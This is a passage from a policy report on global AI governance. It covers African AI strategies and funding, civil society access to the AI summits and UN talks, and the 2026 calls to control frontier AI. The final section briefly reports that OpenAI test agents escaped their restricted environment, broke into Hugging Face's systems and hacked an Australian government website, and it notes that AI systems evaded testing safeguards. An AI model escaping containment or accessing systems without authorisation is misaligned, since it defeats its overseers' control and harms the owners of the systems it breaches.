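| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Of the nine countries that appear in both columns, four have a lower safety grade for their speeches than for their strategies, and only South Africa has a higher one. A minister opening a technology fair has little reason to dwell on risk, so the strategies are probably a better guide to a government's priorities.

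The safety grade covers ethics, governance and all kinds of risk. Iluobe and Selvan separate "proximate" risks, which come from systems already in use, from "structural" ones, such as power concentrating in a few companies or states, or AI systems pursuing goals harmful to people. Governments that discussed safety wrote overwhelmingly about proximate risks: disinformation, data privacy, bias, cybersecurity and disruption to jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained discussion of structural risks, though they credit Morocco with going further than any other African country on advanced AI. Their conclusion that structural risks seemingly get "no attention at all" overstates their findings.

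### What the grades can support

Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that strategies tend to promise more than governments can deliver, that speeches depend on the occasion, and that they had to leave out some material because of language problems. They also report no measure of agreement between readers, so someone else might have graded the same documents differently.

Iluobe and Selvan graded no strategies from outside Africa, so their study cannot show that African governments care less about safety than others do. They also say that Africa is not unique in putting adoption first. Outside Africa, 78 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

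How the two kinds of risk are divided also affects the result. Kenya's strategy lists "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as problems, and Iluobe and Selvan discuss these among the proximate concerns. But by Iluobe and Selvan's own definition, concentrated power and dependence on foreign technology are structural risks, and African governments say quite a lot about those. The governments mostly leave out loss of control, which was central at Bletchley.

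### The African Union's strategy

The same pattern appears in the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which ministers adopted in Accra in July 2024. Its main list of risks has four groups:

- environmental damage, including the use of scarce fresh water to cool data centres
- bias, discrimination and loss of privacy
- wider gaps between men and women, lost jobs, unequal access to AI and the use of creative work without permission
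- threats to African values, including disinformation, manipulated elections, foreign influence and the misuse of Indigenous knowledge

Much of the African Union's list of AI risks would fit in the Bletchley Declaration's paragraph on everyday risks, but the concerns about water, Indigenous knowledge and how foreign AI could undermine national sovereignty would be new there. The list does not include biological weapons or loss of control.

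A separate section on safety sorts threats into digital, political and physical ones. It takes this classification from an annex to the British government's discussion paper on frontier AI, so part of the AU's thinking on safety comes from the host of the Bletchley summit. The AU also discusses autonomous weapons and the danger that an AI system provokes a conflict by wrongly predicting one. The UN Dialogue's mandate covers neither subject.

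The AU takes no position of its own on the most extreme risks, but it recommends that its Commission lead Africa's part in debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI". In 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights asked states to keep AI under human control and wanted to make this a human rights principle. It was probably thinking of machines that make decisions about people, not of models that escape their developers.

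The AU plans an expert group on peace and security, a centre of excellence on AI safety, an annual safety conference and African-led research on short-, medium- and long-term risks. It also wants a regional fund for responsible AI, but names no sum, and would like most investment to come from African governments and companies. The first phase covers 2025 and 2026. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028.

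Officials from the African Union (AU), regional economic blocs, the African Development Bank and UN agencies contributed to the AU's continental AI strategy, along with a few independent researchers. The *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (May 2024) acknowledges UNESCO's "Technical and Financial support", while the final version acknowledges only its technical support.

### The Kigali declaration

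Rwanda's technology ministry and its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution hosted the Kigali summit with the World Economic Forum, according to C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025). The centre prepared the declaration with the Kenyan company Qhala and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that promotes digital projects. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI declaration at global summit* (2025) reports that more than 50 countries contributed and that the Gates Foundation supported the launch.

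AI Expo Africa's copy of the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52 states, the African Union and Smart Africa as signatories. Of Africa's 54 UN members, only Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are not listed.

The signatories name hardly any specific risks. They want safeguards for privacy, transparency, human dignity and the environment, but do not mention bias, job losses, disinformation, weapons or loss of control. In the preamble they refer to the outcomes of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits but restate none.

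Most of the text is about building an industry. The governments promise training, shared datasets, "sovereign compute infrastructure" and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. They endorse an Africa AI Council and an African scientific panel that would study risks as well as opportunities. They also announce a $60 billion fund from public, private and philanthropic sources.

### The promised money and bodies

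Nine months later, the fund still existed largely on paper, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). Nobody had explained who would contribute or how the fund would prevent corruption. Public debt across the continent averaged 66% of GDP in 2024, so the governments that promised the fund had little money to spare.

Smaller plans have since multiplied.

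| Plan | Amount | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund, Kigali | $60 billion | Largely on paper, January 2026 |
| AI Fund for Africa, Africa AI Council | $1 billion in listed instruments | Outline, March 2026 |
| AI 10 Billion, African Development Bank and UN Development Programme | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | Starting in five countries, October 2026 |
| Initiative of the United Arab Emirates | $1 billion | Just over 10% in use, November 2026 |
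| Moroccan start-up fund | $256 million | Planned, November 2026 |

The Council's outline is the closest successor to the Kigali promise. THD's *Afrique : un fonds de 2,5 milliards de dollars envisagé* gives $2.5 billion in its headline, but the four instruments it describes add up to $1 billion, a sixtieth of the sum promised in Kigali. They cover investment, innovation contests and technical assistance, and none is specifically for testing whether AI systems are safe.

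The African Development Bank and UNDP launched their AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026 (allAfrica, *African Development Bank, UNDP and Partners Launch the Ai 10 Billion Initiative*, 2026). They aim to reach 20 countries by the end of 2027. The programme mainly coordinates other investors' capital and does not pay for projects outright (*AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). The East African Community has also promised a regional fund (*East Africa Moves to Coordinate AI Strategy With Regional Fund*). In November, Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the development bank, proposed a separate $10 billion fund (Whitehead, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*, 2026).

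The Emirati initiative is the only one reported to be partly in use already. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026) explains that the Abu Dhabi Exports Office supports Emirati exporters, including by lending to governments that buy from them. An African ministry that borrows on these terms gets its system sooner, but it buys from an Emirati exporter, which is the opposite of buying "Africa-first".

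Governments have made more progress on creating new bodies than on funding. Smart Africa named the 15 members of the Africa AI Council in November 2025. The AU's Peace and Security Council has a five-member advisory group on AI, which matches the expert group in the AU strategy. On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance started an "AI Leaders Collective" to turn priorities into results, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). The safety centre of excellence seems to have progressed less, since Orembo was still arguing in 2026 that the AU should set up a regional safety institute.

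### Differences between African states

Mauritius adopted the continent's first national AI strategy in 2018 (Nanyang Technological University, Singapore, 2026). Six countries had one by July 2024, and Gabon was still finishing its own in November 2026. Electricity supply is even more uneven. South Africa and North Africa have about 65% of the continent's power but less than 20% of its people, according to the Institute for Security Studies in *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty*.

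Morocco has the top safety grade in both columns of the study and is also planning a fund to develop AI at home instead of importing it (Whitehead's *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups* (2026)). Côte d'Ivoire and Zambia have low grades in both columns. Rwanda hosted the Kigali summit and wants to be a continental centre for AI, but its strategy gives more space to safety than Egypt's or Senegal's.

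Positions differ even within the AU. Iluobe and Selvan class the AU as a Governance Advocate, but they class the Ethiopian government as a Development Champion. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, is the AU's designated champion for AI. He said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

### Why advanced AI ranks low

African governments may have weighed the risks and put other problems first. Katusiime's *Kigali AI Summit backs $60bn fund* reports that President Paul Kagame of Rwanda acknowledged uncertainty about privacy and safety at the summit, but saw no way forward except to use the technology. About 600 million Africans have no electricity. When the continent's leaders met in February 2026, they chose water and sanitation as the African Union's theme for the year and spent much of the meeting on armed conflict (Zawya's *39th Ordinary Session of the Assembly of the African Union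 Concludes* (2026)). African governments can also do something about a bad welfare algorithm, but they have almost no say in how a company in California trains its next model.

Iluobe and Selvan reply that the most important AI risks for Africa are not distant. They cite doctored audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election and attempts to use AI to influence a presidential election in Ghana. These examples are a good reason not to postpone all work on safety. But disinformation is already among the risks that African governments discuss most, so the examples do not show that the governments are wrong to rank loss of control below it. Cyberattacks are a stronger challenge to the governments' priorities, because a more capable model could help criminals attack a hospital in Lusaka as easily as one in London, and Lusaka has fewer specialists to respond.

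Another explanation is that governments cannot study such risks even if they want to. The AU reports that many meetings take place in expensive cities, that some technical discussions are beyond the experts available, and that much of the continent's talent has moved abroad. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* adds that ministries are only beginning to coordinate their work on AI. Privacy is easier to handle because data protection laws already exist. The number of African countries with one has more than doubled in a decade, and Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, expect these laws to play a key role in regulating AI.

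The study's grades only partly support this explanation. Kenya, the only African member of the safety institutes' network, scores fairly well on safety. Egypt has a national AI council and has had an AI strategy since 2021, but its strategy has the same low grade as Mauritania's.

Foreign funders and suppliers may also have influenced the order of priorities. Iluobe and Selvan believe they have, citing research on how large technology companies shape policy. Such companies certainly have the opportunity. The Africa AI Council's eight members from outside government include executives from Google, Microsoft and Orange and a director of the Gates Foundation (allAfrica, *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council*, 2025). The Chinese company Huawei has pledged more than $400 million for African data centres and 5G laboratories, according to the Social Science Research Council.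 In Gabon, officials reviewed the draft national strategy with development partners (Whitehead, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*, 2026).

None of this proves that a funder changed a priority. Outside influence can also push towards safety, as the AU's use of the British paper shows. Iluobe and Selvan themselves thank participants at a conference of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider advanced AI one of the world's most urgent problems. Comparing drafts from before and after funders commented would provide better evidence.

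The first explanation probably accounts for most of the pattern. Even the cautious strategies of Morocco and South Africa put development first, and governments worldwide put capacity building first in their submissions to the UN Dialogue. Lack of capacity better explains why countries that take safety seriously, such as Nigeria and Kenya, still write so little about loss of control.

### The cost of waiting

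Iluobe and Selvan argue that postponing the question will leave governments with fewer choices later, because infrastructure, contracts and rules are hard to reverse. Suppose a health ministry borrows to put its patient records on a foreign company's cloud for ten years. If it decides in year three that the company's model is unsafe, it may have to pay for two systems or keep the one it distrusts. International standards that other countries write without African governments are also hard to reverse.

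The opposing argument is that staff time is limited. Kenya votes in 2027, and researchers identified 17 major coordinated disinformation campaigns there in 2025, according to Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?*. If a ministry has only a handful of AI specialists, working on loss of control leaves them less time for the election. Iluobe and Selvan consider the two kinds of work complementary because disinformation weakens the democratic oversight that should restrain concentrated power, but that is an equally good reason to work on disinformation first.

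The case against waiting is strongest for contracts, because governments are already buying data centres and cloud services, and a lawyer can ask for the right to inspect a system or change supplier without knowing much about frontier models. The case is weaker for research on loss of control. A country that builds no frontier models loses little by leaving most of that research to others for a few years, as long as someone represents it when governments agree on limits.

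African governments could share that task. The AU strategy already provides for common positions before major meetings, and Nalwoga recommends using it for this purpose. African governments also have growing influence in some forums. Kagame co-chairs a commission on AI that the International Telecommunication Union launched in July 2026, and Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, notes that the commission's largest contingent of policymakers is from Africa. But the commission is mainly about trust in AI and its wider use, so a seat there gives African governments little say over limits on frontier models.

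## Civil society, workers and Indigenous peoples in the talks

A government can take part in every negotiation on AI and still not represent everyone it governs. Matt Buckley's *Tech workers say* reports that in June 2023 Luke Elgar of Britain's Communication Workers Union told a meeting in Parliament that employers track postal workers and that an algorithm sets how fast they walk. Five months later the British government hosted the Bletchley summit and left workers' rights off the agenda. People whose concerns their government leaves out rely on unions, campaign groups and Indigenous organisations, which first have to be admitted to the talks and see a draft while it can still be changed.

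### The open letter before Bletchley

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The coordinators were the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions; Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights; and Connected by Data, which wants communities to have more say over data. Adam Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) names Amnesty International, Privacy International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute among the signatories, along with American, European and international union confederations.

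The signatories objected that the summit was a "closed door event" about remote risks, and that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for those systems. They wanted attention to harms people already suffered, such as losing a job because of an algorithm or being treated unfairly over a loan because of a postcode. Above all, they demanded that the communities most exposed to such harms have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at Bletchley and in the work that followed.

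They argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones, and did not ask the government to drop frontier risks. In an interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering, Mary Towers of the TUC similarly thought the risks of artificial general intelligence worth considering, as long as immediate risks were not neglected. She also wanted workers to have the same rights over their data as their employers have.

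The UK government's list of 46 academic and civil society organisations at Bletchley includes no unions, so the complaint about exclusion was right about them. It was less accurate about critics in general, since the list includes the AI Now Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

Twelve of the organisations and individuals admitted to the talks issued their own statement, which the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* reproduces. They called for independent testing required by law, legal liability when systems cause harm, and regulators with the power to impose sanctions. They also said their views were "the perspectives of a limited few" and could not replace those of the communities AI affects, particularly outside the Global North.

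### What the British government replied

The government does not appear to have published a reply to the letter, but a minister had already answered most of it. On 26 October Frances O'Grady, a former head of the TUC who now sits in the House of Lords, asked whether the summit would address risks to workers and whether the government would invite the TUC. According to Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2023), Viscount Camrose replied that the summit would focus on frontier risks, not the labour market. He thanked union representatives for their engagement so far and looked forward to more of it "after the Summit", but did not say whether the TUC would be invited.

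In November, when an MP asked for the list of invitations, the UK government said it had "engaged widely" beforehand. This engagement was 24 events. The government named six partners for its public dialogue: the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, the trade association techUK and the Founders Forum, a network for entrepreneurs. None is a union or a human rights group. Even so, people at the events raised bias, job losses, disinformation and autonomous weapons, so the government heard about many of the harms in the letter.

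Some outside advice seems to have had an effect. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* that the original proposal focused heavily on existential risk and biosecurity, and that it widened after feedback over the summer to include misinformation on a scale that could damage democratic institutions. This fits the Bletchley Declaration, which lists disinformation among the dangers that frontier systems could amplify. Birtwhistle did not say whose feedback led to the change. Timing may have mattered, since the advice that seems to have worked came months before the summit, while the open letter came when governments had little time left to change anything.

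### The public consultation before Paris

Before the Paris summit, five organisations ran a consultation, open to anyone online, that asked, "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" The organisers were the university Sciences Po, the AI & Society Institute, The Future Society, France's National Digital Council and the online consultation platform Make.org. Participants could propose an answer and vote on other people's. An algorithm ranked the proposals by these votes and by labels such as "realistic" or "nonsense", and the organisers grouped the most popular ones into six themes.

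*What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) reports that 11,661 people had taken part in the consultation when it closed on 4 November 2024. They had made 649 proposals and cast 121,325 votes, about ten per person. The theme of monitoring the spread of AI and defining its role in society more clearly had 86% agreement. Because participants chose to take part, this figure measures opinion among interested people, not across any country's population.

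The organisers said they would submit the results to the summit's working groups, according to the *Report of the citizen consultation* (2024). They also consulted more than 200 experts. *Citizens and Experts Unite* (2024), a summary of the combined findings, describes strong public support for robust AI regulation.

It is unclear what the working groups did with this. The Paris signatories did not commit to robust regulation. Their planned network of observatories was the closest match to the 86% theme, but it covers only AI's effects on work, and unions or governments could just as well have suggested it. The organisers were open about how they counted votes, but the French government did not say which proposals it accepted or why it rejected the others.

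Campaigners had more visible success in Paris on the environment. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, who represented the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch there, concluded in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that the debate on AI's sustainability had become part of international politics and would remain so. This has proved partly true, since the New Delhi Declaration covers energy efficiency but not the effects of data centres and mining on people living nearby.

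### New Delhi opens the doors, except on one day

The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi run MAP-AI, a project on participation in AI governance. The Initiative's members include human rights groups and academics, but also companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) presents the project organisers' conclusions about the summits.

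They credit India with opening the summit to the public and putting civil society sessions on the official programme. They also list its expert groups and the officially accredited preparatory events that outside organisations could hold. In Paris, by contrast, a steering committee and working groups had included outsiders, but few could enter the main summit.

But the organisers did not let civil society in on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Hickok and colleagues conclude that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted." Security might explain a restriction that day, but it would not explain why company executives could stay when civil society could not, or why discussions at civil society sessions had so little connection to the decisions on the main agenda.

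Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, describe less obvious barriers. The summit coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. The only all-women panel, where one speaker criticised the exclusion of civil society, was held in a distant room in the last slot of the last day. Alanoca and Okolo put attendance at 600,000, about twice DGA Group's figure for registered delegates, but neither figure measures influence.

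Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite civil society to speak more often but rarely let it help set the agenda or make decisions. They blame the structure of the summits more than any one host. The series has no secretariat, no settled way of choosing hosts and no standard procedure for handling outside contributions. A small organisation in Dhaka therefore has to learn new rules every year, often at short notice, while a large company can assign staff to each summit.

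### Getting hold of the drafts at the UN

The UN gave outsiders earlier access than the summits did, though on uneven terms. In a letter of 31 January 2025, the diplomats leading the talks on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue invited all interested groups to an online meeting on 18 February (United Nations, 2025). People could attend without paying for travel or getting a visa. But the meeting ran from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m., which was 8:30 to 11:30 p.m. in Delhi if the letter used New York time.

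Campaigners also saw the first full draft in April and could object to specific paragraphs. In ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), they criticised a "government-centric approach" to choosing the Panel's members and called for safeguards against domination by companies or states, and for participation by affected communities. The duty to disclose conflicts of interest partly meets the demand for safeguards. As for affected communities, the UN's criteria for balancing the Panel did not include experience of AI's harms.

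A year later, after the co-chairs of the Geneva Dialogue had published a draft programme, civil society groups sent them a detailed list of requests. Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has 32 signatories, and CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger participation in UN AI governance dialogue* reports more than 40, so others probably signed later. They wanted:

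- at least half of the time for speakers from outside government, in sessions where they and governments could answer each other
- background papers at least seven working days in advance
- help with visas, travel and internet access
- a civil society liaison to support the co-chairs, including in drafting the summary
- a public account of how the organisers had used each contribution

These are modest requests, and the last would have been just as useful in Paris. The signatories pointed out that most of them had precedents elsewhere in the UN.

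In May the co-chairs invited governments and other groups to apply to lead the four thematic discussions. Almost 200 people and organisations submitted 366 expressions of interest, according to a letter published by the United Nations (2026). Four of the eight places went to people from outside government. This gave a few organisations a formal role that none had at Bletchley, although the co-chairs may have planned it before they read the letter.

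### The coalitions' account of Geneva

On 31 July five coalitions, including MAP-AI, published their assessment of the Dialogue in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs but found that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented, that speakers covered human rights unevenly, and that governments had few chances to talk directly with other participants. They also asked the UN to help people from the Global South get visas, to confirm places on the speakers' list, and to stop changing panels less than two weeks beforehand.

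The coalitions wrote while they could still hope to influence the co-chairs' summary. The two documents agree on capacity building. The coalitions wanted support for regulators, public administrations and communities that produce their own data, and the co-chairs called for capacity, "not access alone". Governments had made the same point in their submissions, so the agreement does not show that the coalitions persuaded anyone.

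The documents differ more on human rights. Both apply human rights throughout an AI system's life, but the coalitions also wanted the summary to name uses that governments should ban or suspend. Their examples include mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, systems that enable lethal force, and systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The four areas of convergence contain no such list. The coalitions cite a 2024 General Assembly resolution as support, but it only calls on states not to use, or to stop using, systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

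They also asked for AI's environmental footprint to become a priority, with mandatory impact assessments. The environment is not among the four areas either.

The proposed bans cover both frontier risks and deployment harms. Groups that campaign against police face recognition can evidently also worry about biological weapons, so admitting more of them to the talks would not necessarily push frontier risks off the agenda.

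### Five demands from Global South coalitions

Two of the five coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, went further in a statement published three days before the Dialogue. APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) argues that a few American and Chinese corporations dominate AI while communities in the South supply the labour, minerals, land, energy and water. It concludes that the emerging order "lacks legitimacy" and that the many summits have not dealt with these problems.

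They asked the Dialogue to commit to ending "AI extractivism", applying the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, addressing corporate impunity, designing fair rules for data, and investing in public computing power around the world.

The second demand draws on a principle of environmental law that all countries share responsibility for a problem, but those that contributed more to it, or have more means to solve it, must do more. Applied to AI, it could oblige the United States and China to pay for safety tests in languages their companies neglect. Climate negotiators can measure each country's emissions, but governments have no agreed measure of responsibility for AI's harms and would have to negotiate one. The Dialogue also has no power to make anyone pay.

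The demand for public computing power is more practical, because it overlaps with António Guterres's proposed fund. China's new organisation could help meet it, but would not resolve the coalitions' wider complaint, which is about Chinese as well as American companies.

### Data workers and Indigenous peoples

The workers who label data for AI systems have had little visible part in these talks. In the statement that the AI Now Institute reproduced, participants at Bletchley mentioned software that influences workers' pay and wellbeing, but not the people who label data. The summit's guest list included no unions or data workers' associations. Data labellers in Kenya founded such an association in 2025, but it is unclear whether any later summit or the Dialogue has admitted one.

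Other groups have raised some of data workers' concerns. The Global South coalitions condemned "dehumanising labor" in model training, and the five coalitions in Geneva wanted minimum standards for labour practices throughout AI production. A data worker might want something more specific from a government or company, such as a minimum rate per task, counselling after labelling violent images, or the right to know which company will use the work. General statements about the value chain can easily omit these details.

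Unlike interest groups, many Indigenous peoples have their own governments and laws, but the UN resolution divides participants into states and "relevant stakeholders". The Sámi of Norway, Sweden and Finland, for example, elect parliaments. A Sámi parliament would presumably attend in the same category as a software company, or depend on a Nordic government to include it in a delegation.

Indigenous data-sovereignty groups want control over data as well as a place in the talks. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, assert Indigenous peoples' authority to control data about their communities, lands and knowledge. That authority can conflict with open-data proposals that other developing-country advocates welcome. Open datasets may help a university in Dakar train a model in Wolof, but a community may not want outsiders to copy recordings of its ceremonies.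 The coalitions in Geneva partly recognised this conflict by asking for consent-based data and for communities' right to manage its reuse.

No Indigenous organisation appears on the Bletchley list. Two signatories of the April 2026 letter, Rhizomatica and Redes por la Diversidad, Equidad y Sustentabilidad, work with Indigenous communities in Mexico on communications, but that work does not give them authority to agree to anything for those communities.

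### What side events can influence

Alanoca and Okolo observe that, as official summits narrow their focus, side events have become more formal meeting places for people who work on AI ethics and safety. Their examples from New Delhi include AI Safety Connect, the Global South AI Research Colloquium and MAP-AI's own meeting, which drew more than 400 people.

On the day of the open letter, campaigners held a side event in London, the "People's Summit", with its own research and demands, according to The Citizens' *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety* (2023). The TUC was due to speak at another forum the next day, so Buckley's claim that workers had no voice even at fringe events is overstated. Side events have since grown, and safety specialists who were close to the centre of the agenda in 2023 now meet there too.

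An event held in the same week as a summit can do little to change the declaration. In New Delhi, negotiators had settled the declaration's substance at least nine days before the leaders met. Side events also cannot make a minister or chief executive attend and answer questions.

They can have more influence on whatever comes next. MAP-AI drew on its two days of discussions in New Delhi when it advised the UN Dialogue. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that immediately after the Dialogue, MAP-AI held another meeting in Geneva, where both co-chairs spoke. Participants asked for more openness about how the organisers shape the agenda and use contributions. This was well timed, because the co-chairs still had to write their summary. The group discussions had a rule against revealing who said what, which let people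 speak freely but prevents outsiders from tracing whether a particular suggestion reached the text.

The five coalitions want the next co-chairs to attend the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to civil society that falls about halfway between the two Dialogues. This would give outsiders a hearing before the agenda is fixed. They may also need similar access elsewhere. In July 2026, campaigners were already asking, in ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), for meaningful participation in the International Telecommunication Union's new AI commission.

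### Who elected the campaigners?

Governments can object that nobody voted for these groups and that foundations in rich countries pay for many of them. A digital rights organisation in Kampala that depends on an American grant, for example, may follow the donor's priorities. It may also know less about what farmers want than a member of parliament elected from a rural district.

The objection is weakest against unions, whose members elect their leaders. The international confederation that signed the Bletchley letter represents 191 million workers in 167 countries and territories, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. But those members did not vote on the letter, and many people who label data from home belong to no union.

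How strongly the objection applies to other groups depends on what they are asking for. A group needs a strong mandate to make decisions for other people, but not to present evidence that a welfare algorithm wrongly cut off someone's payments, because others can check the evidence. Most requests in the April letter also did not require a strong mandate: time to speak, papers in advance and an explanation of what happened to contributions. The question of mandate was more serious for the UN draft of July 2025, which would have let civil society groups and companies endorse a declaration.

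The companies are also unelected, and about 40 organisations, most of them commercial, attended Bletchley. Some of the governments in these forums do not face free elections, and their critics at home may be able to speak safely only through an organisation abroad.

Foreign funding is a good reason for disclosure. The UN resolution already requires it from donors who pay for people to attend the Dialogue, and organisers could ask every group that speaks to name its main funders. At least 20 of the 32 groups on the April letter are based in the Global South, four of them in Bangladesh, but a group's location does not show who funds it and is a poor guide to its independence. The next two meetings, in New York and Geneva, will be expensive to attend, and public money for travel would reduce groups' dependence on foundations and companies.

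## The September 2026 calls to control and slow frontier AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An OpenAI agent also hacked an Australian government website, and the company told the government months later by emailing a general address, according to *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026), a Hungarian news report by 444.

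By late September, heads of government were discussing loss of control over AI. In one week, leaders from 20 states called for control of frontier models, the heads of three AI companies addressed the UN Security Council, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In the General Assembly's annual debate, 128 delegations spoke about AI, compared with five in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*.

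### A petition from inside the companies

The idea of "pacing" AI reached governments partly through the companies' own staff. In "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports. They feared that once AI systems do most of the work of building better ones, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wanted governments to be ready to slow AI progress, but did not ask for a pause or propose slowing today's models, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

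They wanted to involve governments because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and a country that does so falls behind other countries. Each has a reason to keep going, even if all would prefer a slower pace. The signatories disagreed about the remedy. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines preferred that companies design voluntary mechanisms before the government steps in.

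The petitioners addressed only the United States government. That was sensible, since it has the most power over their employers, but it gave developing countries no role in the plan. Some campaigners want to go much further. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records their demand to stop frontier development altogether.

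### The Call for Control

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, the day the UN's scientific panel published its brief on loss of control. The text, available in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is about a page long. The leaders write that AI systems have recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They make three demands:

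1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
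3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first demand does not specify who would make testing mandatory. Companies can promise to test their models, as sixteen did in Seoul, but only a government can require them to.

The third demand would change the most if governments acted on it. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which extra safeguards or consultations are meant to begin. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, and the only government it should consult is its own, "as appropriate". The new institution, which would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, could include other governments in the discussion once a model crossed a threshold. The Philippine government, for example, might then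 learn of a dangerous model before someone in Manila misused it.

But the leaders ask states only to "explore" this. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the Call creates no agency, defines no thresholds and imposes no testing. The word "binding" does not appear in the Call, although a report on the Swiss financial news site cash.ch describes the institution as setting binding standards.

The leaders want to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". This makes access a condition that safety measures have to meet, whereas the Bletchley Declaration addressed development in a separate paragraph. The leaders do not explain how to measure the gap or who would pay to keep it from growing. The condition also covers only AI's benefits, and a country can have plenty of AI products without any influence over where the thresholds are set. The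 second demand comes closer to providing that influence, because a government with evaluators it trusts can dispute a company's test results.

### The first signatories

The Call had 22 first signatories from 20 states. Both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The table uses the same 2023 population figures as the Bletchley count.

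| UN regional group | Signatory states | Share of the group | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Türkiye | 11 of 29 | 4.0% |
| Asia and the Pacific | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | 4 of 54 | 0.5% |
| Eastern European | Estonia, Latvia, Moldova | 3 of 23 | 0.1% |
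| African | Kenya, South Africa | 2 of 54 | 1.4% |
| Latin American and Caribbean | None | 0 of 33 | 0% |
| Total | 20 states | 20 of 193 | 6.0% |

The Call's signatories make up 10% of UN members and 6% of the world's population. At Bletchley the shares were 15% and 61%. The Call's figures don't count the Commission's signature for every EU member, because that would misleadingly include France, whose leaders did not sign. Counting it that way would raise the Call's total to 39 states with about 9.5% of the world's population.

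None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed the Call. Hindustan Times names the United States, China, Britain and France as absent, and Russia did not sign either. Nor did India, Brazil, Nigeria, Japan or South Korea. Of the six countries where the original Seoul companies were based, only Canada and the United Arab Emirates signed. Most of the leaders who want control of frontier AI therefore have no frontier developer subject to their own laws.

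The Call did not divide countries into camps. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa had joined China's new AI organisation two months earlier.

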